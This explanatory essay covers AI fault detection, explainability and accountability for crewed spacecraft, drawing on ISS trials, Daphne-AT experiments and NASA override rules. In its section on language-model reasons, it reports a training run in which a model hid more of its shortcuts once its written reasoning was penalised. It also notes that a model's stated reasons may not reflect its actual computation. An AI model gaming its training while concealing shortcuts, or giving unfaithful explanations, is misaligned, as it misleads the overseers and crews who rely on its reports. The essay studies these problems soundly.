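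Long tests can also expose slow imbalances. In 1991, eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona. Over 16 months, the oxygen level fell from about 21% to about 14%. Microbes in the soil were consuming oxygen, but the concrete hid the cause by absorbing much of the carbon dioxide they gave off.

None of these chambers could reproduce months of weightlessness, so their occupants did not lose bone as astronauts do. Bubbles rose out of liquids on their own, whereas the station needs separators to remove them, and dust settled instead of floating into smoke detectors. The chambers also never went through a launch. Chen and colleagues report that station modules leak 12 to 15 times as much in orbit as in ground tests, mainly because of launch vibration and the extra joints between modules.

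### Ageing machines, a changing crew and few faults

The conditions a life-support controller has to handle change over the years. Heat exchangers wear out gradually, and sensors in the air ducts detect stray water more often and for longer. *ISS ECLS System Overview of Events 2023* (Robinson, Balistreri and colleagues, 2024) lists events in that year alone involving the carbon dioxide remover's beds, heater controller, blower and valves.

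A fault detector trained on new equipment may raise more false alarms as the equipment ages. If engineers keep retraining it on recent data, it may learn to treat a slow failure as normal. One remedy is to judge the system mainly by cabin conditions, which have fixed limits, and to require that it handle worn equipment.

The crew is also part of the control loop. People exercise, change the temperature, stir up dust and repair the machines. Control choices that meet the requirements can still affect them. NASA estimates that carbon dioxide must average less than 2.5 mmHg over a week to keep the risk of headaches below 1%. A controller that saved power by holding the level at exactly 3 mmHg would comply with the limit but cause more headaches. Conventional control does not always meet the limit. *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight* (Evans, 2025) gives the usual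 range on the ISS as 2.3 to 5.3 mmHg.

Training data on faults are scarce because so few life support systems exist. Jones contrasts the single operational system on the ISS with about a billion cars. *Unraveling Anomalies in Time* (2024) studies a system in which plants help supply food and recycle air and water. The researchers had no confirmed examples of faults and no clear definition of an unhealthy state, so they used methods that find unusual stretches of data and sort them into types. These methods can flag a problem, but without confirmed faults nobody can calculate how many they miss.

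Data from Earth can fill part of the gap. *Operation-Aware Health Management for Environmental Control and Life Support System* proposes to test diagnosis methods on a water recycling system in a NASA building. That would provide data from real pumps with real wear, but it would not capture the effects of weightlessness, which the designers of the urine processor did not anticipate.

### Missed faults and false alarms

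*Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*, by Frank, Iverson and colleagues, describes a trial in 2014 and 2015 that produced error rates from orbit. For seven months, crews used advisory software to manage a water-quality analyser. One program, IMS, was trained on earlier data and flagged unusual behaviour. Another, HyDE, compared the readings with an engineering model and named the likely fault. The software processed 59 runs of the analyser, and the team compared its results with experts' judgement.

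IMS classified 52 of the 59 runs correctly, or 88%. But the experts found problems in only seven runs, so a program that never raised an alarm would also have scored 88%. IMS flagged five of those seven runs. It also raised false alarms on five of the 52 normal runs, so half of its alarms were false.

HyDE detected all four runs with an actual fault, including the two problems that IMS missed, and raised no false alarms. Together the two programs flagged every problem run. But HyDE identified the correct cause in only two of the four cases. In one of the others, the cause was a bad container of buffer solution, which the model did not include. In the other, a failure elsewhere had made the cabin too warm, but HyDE wrongly identified the analyser's chiller as the cause because it could only diagnose faults within the analyser.

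The crew assessed 15 runs with the software's help and got 14 right. Its one error was to judge a faulty run normal. Only four runs were faulty, so the crew missed a quarter of them. The numbers are too small to compare people and software reliably.

False alarms become a bigger problem when faults are rare. In the trial, about one run in eight had a problem. If only one check in 1,000 did, the same error rates would produce about 96 false alarms per 1,000 checks and, on average, less than one correct alarm. *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications* (2020) says that for spacecraft generally, a missed fault can end the mission, while even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm the operators.

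Engineers can weigh the harm of missing a fault against the harm of a false alarm. If missing a fault is 1,000 times as harmful, an alarm is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds about 0.1%. Most alarms from a well-designed detector can therefore be false. But people may respond to false alarms by switching the detector off.

Chen and colleagues report that the automatic fire response on the ISS started at least 20 times in six years, always without a fire, even though the US smoke detectors wait for three high readings in a row. Each response can shut down the oxygen generator abruptly, which may damage it. Operators therefore disable smoke detectors during activities such as weekly cleaning, and the crew has to watch for smoke instead. In this way, false alarms can increase the chance of missing a real fire.

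### AI for habitats beyond Earth orbit

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train life-support controllers in simulation. Jones describes two such studies from 2004. In one, the learned controller kept a simulated mission going longer than an expert-designed controller did, but it exploited nonlinear effects in the simulator, which real equipment may not share. In the other, the controller learned to manage water recovery so well that lack of water no longer ended the mission.

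Much of the later work aims to inform people rather than replace them. A 2018 design for deep-space habitats used a probabilistic network to find the fault that best explains the readings. Daphne-AT, the subject of Texas A&M University's *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Treatment during Long Duration Exploration Missions*, detects and diagnoses faults and recommends a response. Researchers are testing it with people. *Bayesian thermal digital twin for a space habitat* (2026) uses a continually updated model of the temperatures in a habitat after an impact.

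As of Jones's 2019 review, no learned controller had authority over a crew's air, water or cabin pressure, and the station still relied on conventional controllers. In their two 2025 accounts, Chen and colleagues describe conventional automation, commands from the ground and written emergency rules. They recommend AI to support anomaly detection and decision-making for future commercial stations.

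There is a reasonable argument for keeping life support controls simple. Boulanger and Jones wrote in 2003 that simple controls are adequate for life support, and that advanced ones add complexity without clearly making it more reliable. In a 2019 review, Jones still ranked better recycling and reliability above AI, but added that systems with more complete recycling and smaller reserves would need more capable control. A learned controller could start with decisions that are slow and easy to reverse, such as when to run the water processor. With written limits on tank levels, the crew would have days to correct a bad choice.

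## Explainability and whether explanations help crews

Most life-support faults leave hours to respond, so software will often give advice and leave the decision to the crew, who must judge whether the advice is right. Explanations are meant to help, but they can only do so if they give the software's real reasons and people use them to reject bad advice as well as accept good advice.

### Explainability and similar terms

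Suppose a crewed capsule with four reaction wheels is approaching a space station, and the bearing of wheel 2 starts to drag. The motor draws 1.3 amperes instead of the normal 0.9, and the wheel is warming up. A neural network that monitors the wheels gives wheel 2 a fault score of 0.9 out of 1 and recommends switching it off.

Explainability depends partly on the person who needs the reasons for an output, while interpretability is a property of the model alone. Narayan and Martin, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, call a model interpretable if people can understand how it works, and explainable if they can't but someone can still convey the reasons for its output. A weighted sum of three readings is interpretable because each weight shows how much a reading counts. A network with thousands of weights is not, so explaining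 its output requires a separate method.

Transparency means that information about a system, such as its code, weights and training data, is open to inspection. An operator could publish all 5,059 weights of a small network and still tell an astronaut nothing useful. Traceability is the ability to link an output to its sources, such as the sensor readings, the software version and the original requirement. With a traceable monitor, engineers can establish that version 7 raised the alarm from the readings at 14:05:10, but not why those readings led to an alarm.

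### Four people, four explanations

The same alarm raises a different question for each person who has to deal with it:

| Person | What they must decide | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Astronaut with two minutes | Whether to switch off wheel 2 before docking | The likely fault, how sure the diagnosis is, and one quick way to check it |
| Flight controller with a few hours | Whether the diagnosis is right, and how to use the wheels from now on | Trends over past weeks, rival causes and the evidence for each |
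| Certifier, before launch | Whether the monitor may fly at all | How it behaves across its operating domain, and where it tends to go wrong |
| Accident investigator | What caused this particular loss | The exact inputs, software version and internal values at each moment |

An explanation that suits one of these people can be useless to another. A good explanation of a single alarm is not enough for the certifier to judge the monitor, and the astronaut has no time to read error rates for every type of fault.

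Crews say they want a lot of explanation. About a fifth of the 123 people invited completed Anderson's survey, and up to 84% of respondents wanted the AI's decisions to be fully explainable, depending on the scenario. But respondents also noted that real-time explanations may not always be feasible. Anderson suggests studying a graded approach, with a minimal explanation during the event and a detailed log afterwards.

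People under pressure may not read even a short explanation. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts worked with a software agent on morally difficult decisions and could ask it for explanations. They seldom did, mainly for lack of time, and found explanations useful mostly in retrospect. They asked most often when the agent's decision differed from their own first choice, so an astronaut's display could show the software's reasons when the crew disagrees with it.

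### Feature attribution

An explanation is faithful if it reports what caused the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and a reader usually cannot tell whether it is faithful. Engineers can test this by changing the factor it cites and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. One popular method, SHAP, borrows its formula from game theory, where it divides a payout fairly among players. Suppose the wheel monitor has only two inputs, and engineers replace each in turn with a typical value:

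| Motor current | Temperature | Fault score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 0.1 |
| Real | Typical | 0.5 |
| Typical | Real | 0.3 |
| Real | Real | 0.9 |

Using the real current raises the score by 0.4 when the temperature is typical and by 0.6 when the temperature is real, so the current's SHAP value is the average, 0.5. The temperature's value, calculated the same way, is 0.3. The two values add up to the full rise in the score from 0.1 to 0.9. The number of combinations of real and typical values doubles with each added input and reaches 65,536 with 16 inputs, so practical programs estimate the SHAP values or exploit the structure of particular models.

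Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the readings and records the monitor's score for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the monitor near the real readings, and presents the weights as the explanation. If the approximation is poor, the explanation is inaccurate. SHAP has a related weakness, because it can use the monitor's scores for combinations of readings that may never occur in a real wheel, such as a high current with a normal temperature. Those scores may mean little.

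Narayan and Martin tested both methods on simulated spacecraft in which they had weakened a wheel or thruster themselves. They therefore knew which two or three readings an explanation ought to rank highly. The fault detector was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and they explained only its correct alarms. They ran 1,000 simulated flights in each scenario:

| Scenario | LIME ranked a relevant reading first | SHAP ranked a relevant reading first |
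|---|---|---|
| Turning in place | 45% | 41% |
| Approaching another craft from a fixed start | 36% | 49% |
| Approaching from random starts | 27% | 32% |

A relevant reading was among the top three in 60 to 82% of cases in the two approach scenarios. The paper describes the explanations as generally high quality, which is reasonable for an engineer who can look through a list. But in the last scenario, an astronaut with time to check only the first item would see an irrelevant reading about two-thirds of the time, even though the alarm was correct.

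These figures measure whether an explanation points to the real fault, which is different from faithfulness. A faithful explanation identifies the readings the detector relied on, even irrelevant ones. SHAP's scores rose and fell with the detector's accuracy, so some of its apparent errors may be faithful explanations of a poor detector.

### Labels from inside the network

Explanations can also come from the network's internal activity. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, used a network that had learned to reproduce normal telemetry from the four reaction wheels of an ESA Earth observation satellite. It raises an alarm when it reproduces the telemetry badly. The team set the threshold so that fewer than one normal stretch of data in 1,000 would trigger a false alarm. After an alarm, further software adds a label in three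 steps:

1. It condenses the activity of one inner layer into 50 numbers.
2. It compares these numbers with 50 clusters of earlier activity and calculates how strongly the new case belongs to each.
3. It looks up how often each cluster occurred with each type of fault in a set of known examples, and combines the results.

Suppose a new case belongs 75% to cluster A and 25% to cluster B, and that 80% of the known cases in A and 30% of those in B were steady shifts in a reading. The label "steady shift" then gets 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3, or about 68%. This takes little computing, so the team considers it feasible on a satellite.

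The team added five types of artificial corruption to real telemetry. The network detected almost all the corrupted data, and when every channel was affected, the labels usually identified the type of corruption. When only one wheel was affected, the method identified the wheel well for sudden spikes and random noise, but for steady shifts and steps it was strongly biased towards the first wheel. Capelli and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the network, and count discovering that bias as a benefit of the method.

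The label helps a certifier, who learns about a weakness before launch, but it could endanger the capsule's crew. A dragging bearing makes the current rise steadily, so the label might name wheel 1 when the fault is in wheel 2. The crew could then switch off the healthy wheel and dock using the faulty one.

The labels are closer to the network's workings than LIME's imitation is, because they come from activity that the alarm depends on. But the alarm also depends on later layers that the method does not examine. The lookup table records only which activity occurred with which faults, so a label can be correct without describing what caused the alarm. The method also cannot label a type of fault that was missing from the known examples.

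### Models that people can read

Engineers can avoid the problem of faithfulness by writing a model that needs no separate explanation. For example, a program might use a rule to report a dragging bearing if the current stays 25% above its expected value for ten seconds while the temperature rises. The rule and the readings that satisfied it are a faithful explanation because they are what the program used to produce the report.

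This works only while the model stays small. A person could follow the yes-or-no questions in any one tree of Narayan and Martin's random forest, but not the combined vote of all the trees, which is why the forest needed SHAP. A short rule may also miss a fault that shows up only as a subtle pattern across many readings.

Some developers now combine readable rules with a language model. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System* (Di, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes SpaceHMchat, an assistant for the staff who look after satellites' power systems. Engineers write a decision tree for working out what a satellite is doing, then turn it into instructions for the language model. The model follows them and writes out each step, starting with whether the solar panel voltage is above 1 volt, which shows whether the satellite is in sunlight. All its conclusions on this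 task were correct.

A person can check each of those steps against the telemetry, so the written reasoning is useful even if the model did not follow it internally. An ordinary program could run the same tree and print the same steps, and they would certainly be the steps it followed, though it would be worse at answering follow-up questions. Doubt about whether the model followed its written reasoning matters more when SpaceHMchat locates faults, a task the model learned from past data. More than 90% of the faults it names are right, but there is no tree against which to check the reason it writes for each judgement.

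### Causal fault models

A causal fault model represents the parts of a spacecraft and how they affect one another. Copernical, a space news site, illustrates the need for one with an example. A spacecraft that follows fixed rules can turn on a heater when an instrument gets cold, but it cannot determine whether the instrument is cold because the spacecraft has entered the Earth's shadow or because a micrometeoroid has damaged a circuit.

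In the capsule, a dragging bearing would raise both the current and the temperature of wheel 2. A faulty current sensor would show a high current but a normal temperature, and a power supply problem would probably affect all four wheels. The temperature is rising and the other wheels are normal, so the bearing is the most likely cause. This explanation also helps the crew check the diagnosis, because a steady temperature over the next few minutes would suggest a faulty sensor instead.

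*AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in an experimental system for a lander on an icy moon such as Europa, where a limited battery would leave little time to wait for instructions from Earth. The system combines several kinds of software, including MONSID, a model-based program that detects faults and identifies their source. The system can then retry an action or recalibrate a damaged robot arm.

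Explanations from a causal model are faithful because the chain of inference that reaches the diagnosis is also the explanation. But a clear, faithful explanation can still be wrong if the real cause lies outside the model. On the International Space Station, HyDE attributed a fault to a water analyser's chiller when the real cause was a warm cabin, which its model did not cover.

### Reasons written by a language model

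The icy-moon system also uses a language model, GPT-4o, to choose where to dig. Other software first divides a camera image into separate objects. The language model then ranks them by scientific interest and by how easily the arm could scoop them up. It writes a reason for its ranking, for example that a site may contain hydrated minerals and looks loose. In a test on a lander mock-up at JPL, going from the first image to a confirmed site took about 8 minutes and 40 seconds.

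Touma and colleagues write that these justifications let operators trace the reasoning and override the choice if necessary. Operators can override it, but the claim about tracing is too strong. A language model generates its reasons as text, which may not describe the calculation that produced the ranking. For the capsule's wheel, a model might write that the high current and temperature suggest a dragging bearing, even though it named wheel 2 because that wheel had failed most often in its training examples.

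Google reported evidence of such omissions in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Judging the model by its written reasoning would therefore have overstated its improvement. Training a crew assistant to write explanations that astronauts like would carry a similar risk.

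The gap is wider when the language model explains another system's decisions. In *Trustworthy Language from Structured Evidence*, Trigg had language models explain a learned drone controller's choices after the fact. The explanations were often fluent and intuitive but contained systematic reasoning failures.

An unfaithful reason can still be useful if someone can test it. Before digging, the lander's arm pushes a cone into the ground to measure how hard the ground is. This checks the claim that the material is loose, whatever led the language model to make it. The lander can't run a similar test of the claim about minerals at that stage.

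### What the Daphne-AT experiments found

Daphne-AT, the Texas A&M assistant for life-support faults, has had the most testing with crews in mind. Most of its answers come from several hundred linked entries on components, faults and procedures. Selva, Josan and colleagues built these entries largely from the procedures of a NASA test habitat, as they describe in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (2022).

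In the first laboratory experiment, 12 people with technical backgrounds and an average age of about 25 each did one session with Daphne-AT and one without. They had to resolve five faults per session in a three-dimensional computer model of the habitat. The results below come from Josan, Dutta and colleagues, in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*:

| Measure | With Daphne-AT | Without |
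|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Mental workload (NASA's Task Load Index) | 46 | 66 |
| Situational awareness, by questionnaire | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The differences in faults resolved and workload were both statistically significant (p = 0.002). The difference in situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). The later journal article, *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (2025), reports that people also took less time with the assistant, and that two parts of the awareness score improved although the total did not.

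The team then tested the assistant in the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a sealed habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews live as if on a mission. In the first mission, each of the four crew members worked alone on six faults, three with Daphne-AT and three without. The crew then worked together on six harder faults, again using the assistant for half of them. In early 2022, Selva and colleagues wrote that all their results so far showed significant improvements in performance, workload and awareness.

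The fuller results were less favourable. Texas A&M Engineering reports that, across eight crews of four who each spent 45 days in HERA, Daphne-AT did not significantly affect how long people took to resolve faults. Selva thinks part of the difference from the laboratory results came from training and experience. The laboratory participants were graduate students, while the HERA crews included engineers and pilots who had more time with the assistant and more practice with the faults.

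That explanation is plausible, because much of the assistant's help is in finding the right procedure quickly, and people who already know the procedures gain less from that. Real astronauts resemble the HERA crews more than they resemble the students, so the HERA result is probably more relevant to faults they have rehearsed. A Mars crew would also meet faults it had never practised, and the laboratory result may be more relevant to those.

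Trust differed little between the two settings. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) gives average trust scores of 30.7 in the laboratory, 26.0 for people working alone in HERA and 30.6 for crews working together. The standard errors are about 3, so chance could easily explain these differences. Josan's figures cover 16 people in four missions, so the university's eight crews presumably include a second campaign.

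These experiments don't show that explanations help, because they compared having an assistant with having none. The benefit could have come from the alarms or the procedures. To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers have to give people the same advice with and without reasons.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Even that comparison can mislead. Suppose a crew faces 100 faults and gets advice on each. When people reject the advice, they find the right answer half the time. Without explanations they accept 75% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. Now suppose that explanations simply make people agree more, so that they accept 95% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice:

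| | Assistant right on 80 of 100 | Assistant right on 40 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without explanations | 75 | 50 |
| Correct answers with explanations | 79 | 42 |

Explanations appear to help with the better assistant, because the crew gets four more faults right. But the crew also follows wrong advice 18 times instead of 10, and does slightly worse than the assistant would alone. With the poor assistant, the same explanations do harm. An experiment therefore has to include wrong advice and count how often people follow it.

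Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) came close to this design in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*. They divided 30 people into three groups and gave each group an assistant with a different level of accuracy (high, medium or low). Everyone diagnosed spacecraft faults in one session with explanations and one without. With explanations, people performed better, felt more confident in their answers, reported better situational awareness and trusted the assistant more.

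The improvement in performance is good evidence that explanations can help with this kind of task. It does not show whether they help people catch errors, because a gain averaged over three groups could come mainly from people accepting more of the good advice. Less encouragingly, the assistant's accuracy significantly affected performance, mental workload and confidence, but not trust.

Hobbs and colleagues write that trust should ideally be calibrated, meaning that it matches how well the system performs in the situation where people will use it. In Dutta and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised trust, but the assistant's accuracy had no detectable effect on it. If that is right, explanations can lead people to trust a system more than its performance justifies. But the experiment had about ten people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

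Research on medical diagnosis shows more directly how people treat wrong advice. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an experiment in which non-experts diagnosed skin disease more accurately with explainable AI, but largely because they deferred to it. They trusted a language model's explanations, right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. Wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians in the same way.

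Expertise probably explains part of this contrast, but the two groups also had different tasks. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, non-experts judged whether pictures of moles showed cancer, while clinicians listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions. A small crew would include both experts and non-experts, and the same person may be an expert on one system, such as the thrusters, and close to a beginner on another, such as the chemistry of the water processor.

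There is also good evidence that explanations can help. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) compared plain AI advice with advice that came with a heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the AI most. Heat maps raised performance by 7.7 percentage points among factory workers looking for defects in electronic products, and by 4.7 points among radiologists looking for lung lesions.

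The likely reason is that these experts could check the explanation quickly. If a heat map highlights one corner of a circuit board, a worker can look there for a fault. A vague sentence about a suspicious pattern gives a non-expert nothing to examine, so they can only choose whether to believe it. Explanations should therefore help people reject wrong advice when checking the reason is much easier than solving the problem from scratch. For example, a crew with a separate current reading can quickly check the claim "Wheel 2 is drawing too much current", but not "The telemetry resembles earlier bearing faults".

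Explanations also take time and attention. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviews 20 papers on explainability, with an average of 285 participants. Several found that explanations increased trust and reliance, especially heat maps in complex visual tasks. Others found that explanations slowed people down, added mental load (particularly when several kinds appeared at once) or failed to increase trust. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, heat maps reduced controllers' workload. Less experienced controllers reported a greater benefit, but some experienced controllers preferred the AI without explanations.

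Trust, preference and performance can thus change in different directions, so surveying astronauts' preferences cannot establish which explanations would help them. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) measures trust, preference, performance, workload and situational awareness for different types of explanation in a spaceflight simulator.

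### Showing confidence and operating limits

A crew can also decide how far to rely on advice if it knows how likely the advice is to be right. Confidence figures are calibrated if, for example, about 85 of every 100 diagnoses marked "85%" are correct. Engineers can check calibration before launch without knowing how the network works inside.

The figure also affects what the crew should do. If a wheel jamming during docking would be ten times as harmful as switching off a healthy one, the crew should switch off wheel 2 whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds one in 11, or about 9%. They cannot tell from a list of the readings that influenced the alarm whether that chance is 5% or 85%.

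*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. Participants diagnosed spacecraft faults in two sessions with an assistant called Daphne. In one session it described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, and in the other it gave numbers with detailed justifications. Participants did worse in the half of the scenarios that were highly uncertain, but the more detailed version was particularly effective at improving their performance there, which is when a crew most needs help. The experiment cannot show whether the numbers or the justifications caused the improvement, because they always appeared together.

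In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, people sorted images with the help of two equally accurate programs, one of which had learned to assess its own competence. The researchers expected people to trust that program more and to rely on it more appropriately. As the title indicates, trust rose. Because the programs were equally accurate, the extra trust is worthwhile only if people also got better at judging when to rely on the program.

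Confidence figures can reveal bad outputs on spacecraft, as they did for Church and Nikolian's satellite images. But both a network's diagnosis and its confidence can be wrong in conditions unlike its training data. Displaying confidence does not always improve decisions either, since alerts for high and low confidence have not made radiologists more accurate.

Calibration is also hard to verify for rare faults. If a monitor assigns 90% confidence to each of 20 diagnoses, about 18 should be right. But even a well-calibrated monitor would get 16 or fewer right about one time in eight, so a result of 16 would not show that the monitor was overconfident. Life-support faults are rare enough that engineers may have to test calibration on simulated faults, which may not resemble real ones.

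Written operating limits partly make up for this, because they do not depend on the network's own estimate. For the capsule's monitor, the card might state that engineers have tested it on one failing wheel at a time, but not while the thrusters are firing. If tests revealed a bias like the one Capelli and colleagues found, the card would also state that the monitor often attributes a steady shift in current to wheel 1. A crew told to switch off wheel 1 would then know to look at the other three first. Software can also warn when readings are unlike any in the tests, as BetterNet's outlier score is meant to do.

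Reasons are still useful alongside the confidence figure, provided the crew can check them. For an astronaut with two minutes, a display could show an 85% chance that wheel 2 is dragging and note that a steady temperature would suggest a faulty current sensor instead. A flight controller could open the trends behind the diagnosis and the other possible causes.

Crews can learn a system's limits by practising with it. Hobbs and colleagues recommend that, as a system matures, operators train on simulators that show them its expected behaviour and where it stops being reliable. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts who felt overwhelmed by the speed of the agent's decisions said they learned more from watching it than from reading its explanations. Simulator training should include wrong advice, given confidently and with plausible reasons, because a crew that has seen only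 correct advice has had no practice in rejecting wrong advice. Crews seem willing to take part, since nearly everyone in Anderson's survey wanted to help develop and train any AI system they would have to use.

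## Accountability, human authority and the law

Explanations can help people judge an AI system's output, but engineers, operators and governments still have to decide who may overrule the system and who is accountable when it fails. They have to decide this before launch, since people may have no chance to intervene afterwards.

### What accountability requires

Accountability, the requirement that identified people or bodies answer for what a system does, is easily confused with responsibility and liability. Suppose a learned controller wastes half of a satellite's fuel because its training left out a common thruster fault. The engineer who drew up the list of faults had responsibility for it, meaning a duty to do that job properly. The mission director who approved the controller is accountable for the approval, and has to explain it and perhaps lose the post. The company may also have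 liability, a legal duty to pay compensation, towards a customer who had a camera on board. It can be liable even if nobody was careless. (International lawyers also use "responsibility" more broadly, for everything a state must answer for.)

Traceability, the ability to link an output to its sources, supports accountability but cannot replace it. Investigators might learn from the logs that version 7 of the network wasted the fuel, but that changes little if nobody has to act on it. The network cannot be accountable, because nobody can fine it or revoke its licence.

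Accountability requires a named person to accept the evidence and the operating limits before flight. This is harder when many organisations build a spacecraft together. The inquiry into the Ariane 5 failure found that project partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided which variables to leave unprotected, so no single person had to defend the choice.

It also needs a record of the inputs, the software version and the commands. For a small controller, this record is small. A network with 10 inputs and 3 outputs, each stored as 4 bytes once a second, produces about 4.5 megabytes a day, and its 5,059 weights take up another 20 kilobytes. A camera that takes a one-megapixel greyscale picture every second produces about 86 gigabytes a day, far more than most spacecraft can send to Earth. Engineers could instead keep only the last few minutes of pictures and save them permanently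 when something goes wrong.

Anderson and Simske (2025), in *Robust Testing and Simulation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Systems in Spacecraft Operations*, recommend logging every software update in a secure tracking system and archiving earlier versions. They recommend this because operators may need to reverse an update, but the archive would also let an investigator rerun the exact network that was flying.

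Finally, someone needs the power to investigate. After an international airline accident, the state where it happened normally leads an inquiry under agreed rules, and the states where the aircraft was built and registered can take part. No comparable arrangement exists for a collision in orbit, so investigators depend on what the operators and their governments choose to release.

### NASA's rules on crew override

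Anderson and Simske also write that human override should always be possible and should be the "final say". NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft are narrower. They are part of human rating, NASA's process for certifying that a system is fit to carry people. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements A Historical Interpretive Perspective* explains that these rules go beyond completing the mission and cover whatever the crew needs to survive.

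The technical rules are in NASA-STD-8719.29, which NASA (2023) first issued on 12 December 2023. NPR 8705.2C, from 2017, still governs the certification process, but NASA announces an update to it in the standard's foreword. NASA's *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (2024) contains separate requirements for missions beyond Earth orbit.

Three rules in the 2023 standard matter most here:

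- Under rule 4.4.2, the crew must be able to override higher-level software manually, including an automatic abort or a change of mode, unless the switch to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe (NASA).
- Under rule 4.5.1, the crew must be able to steer the spacecraft by hand. NASA makes an exception for the climb through the atmosphere, if engineers have determined that the limits on structural loads and heating cancel out the benefits of manual control.
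- Under rule 4.3.9, any function whose loss would be catastrophic must be able to work autonomously. NASA defines this as working without help from Earth, so a fan that the crew cranks by hand would qualify.

The exception in rule 4.4.2 is sensible. A crewed lander 60 metres above the Moon and descending at 20 metres per second would hit the ground within three seconds unless the software kept braking. A pilot who needed four seconds to understand the situation and take the controls would be too late.

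But learned controllers could also widen the exception. A network that saves fuel by braking late and hard creates more moments in which a pilot could not safely take over. Its designers could then use the exception to deny the crew an override that a gentler descent would have allowed. A certifier should therefore ask whether the danger of switching to manual control comes from the mission or only from the way the software flies it.

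### Rockets that destroy themselves

Automatic destruct systems are the clearest case in which human override would defeat the purpose. If a rocket heads towards a populated area, a person or an automatic system has to end its flight before debris can reach people. For decades, a safety officer watched tracking displays and, if necessary, sent a radio command that set off explosives on the rocket or shut down its engines.

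On many rockets, onboard computers now decide whether to destroy the rocket in flight. They work out its position and speed from satellite navigation and motion sensors and compare them with limits that safety analysts loaded before launch. If the rocket crosses a limit, the computers trigger the explosives. SpaceX's Falcon 9 first relied on such a system in February 2017. A rocket moving at 2 kilometres per second travels 10 kilometres if a person takes five seconds to see the problem and respond.

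These systems use written rules rather than learned ones. People exercise their authority over them in advance, by deciding where the rocket may fly. An operator who could cancel the destruct command at the last moment would be under great pressure to save an expensive rocket, and might hesitate too long to protect the people below. For crewed rockets, NASA's human-rating rules have long required the capsule's escape system to fire automatically, with enough time for the capsule to get clear before the explosives go off.

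Such a system failed on the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023. It gave the destruct command automatically, but the rocket held together for roughly another 40 seconds. A human operator could not have helped, because the command had already gone out and the explosives had not broken up the rocket as expected. SpaceX led the investigation under the supervision of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US commercial launches. The FAA closed the case that September with a list of 63 corrective actions. Identified bodies were still accountable for finding the cause and repairing it before the next flight, even though no human could have overridden the failure.

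### The DART collision of 2005

NASA's Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) shows what can happen when people have time to intervene but no way to do so. (NASA later reused the name for a probe that deliberately struck an asteroid.) The spacecraft launched on 15 April 2005 to approach MUBLCOM, a US communications satellite, and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. It could send data to Earth, but its designers gave it no way to receive commands.

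The first eight hours went largely to plan, although the ground crew noticed oddities in the navigation. Once DART was near the satellite, it began to use far too much fuel. Its satellite-navigation receiver measured speed with a constant error. Whenever the software's estimate and the measurements differed too much, the software restarted its estimate from the faulty reading, and the thrusters fired to correct motion that was not real. The simulator used in testing had modelled the receiver as measuring speed perfectly.

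DART also narrowly missed the point in space where it was supposed to switch its main sensor to full tracking, so it never got good measurements of the distance to MUBLCOM. Its collision-avoidance software relied on the same wrong position as its navigation. The software calculated that DART was about 130 metres away and retreating when it was actually approaching at 1.5 metres per second. About 11 hours into a planned 24-hour mission, DART collided with MUBLCOM. Both spacecraft survived, but the 110-million-dollar mission failed.

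DART had no receiver for commands, so the ground crew could only watch. A command to back away, sent during any radio contact in roughly the three hours before the collision, would probably have prevented it. DART was slow enough for people to intervene, unlike a rocket veering off course. Leaving out the receiver was a design choice that someone could have been asked to justify before launch.

Accountability afterwards was only partial. NASA appointed a board that had access to the data and the staff and found the causes. But because of export-control rules, NASA published only a summary of the board's report, so outside engineers could not check all of the reasoning.

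### AstroForge's Autonomy-1

The asteroid-mining company AstroForge plans to fly its Autonomy-1 mission without commands from the ground. Data will flow only from the spacecraft to the ground, according to Wall, whose report the Ukrainian science site Футуро published in translation. The mission is to launch in 2027 on the first flight of Stoke Space's Nova rocket.

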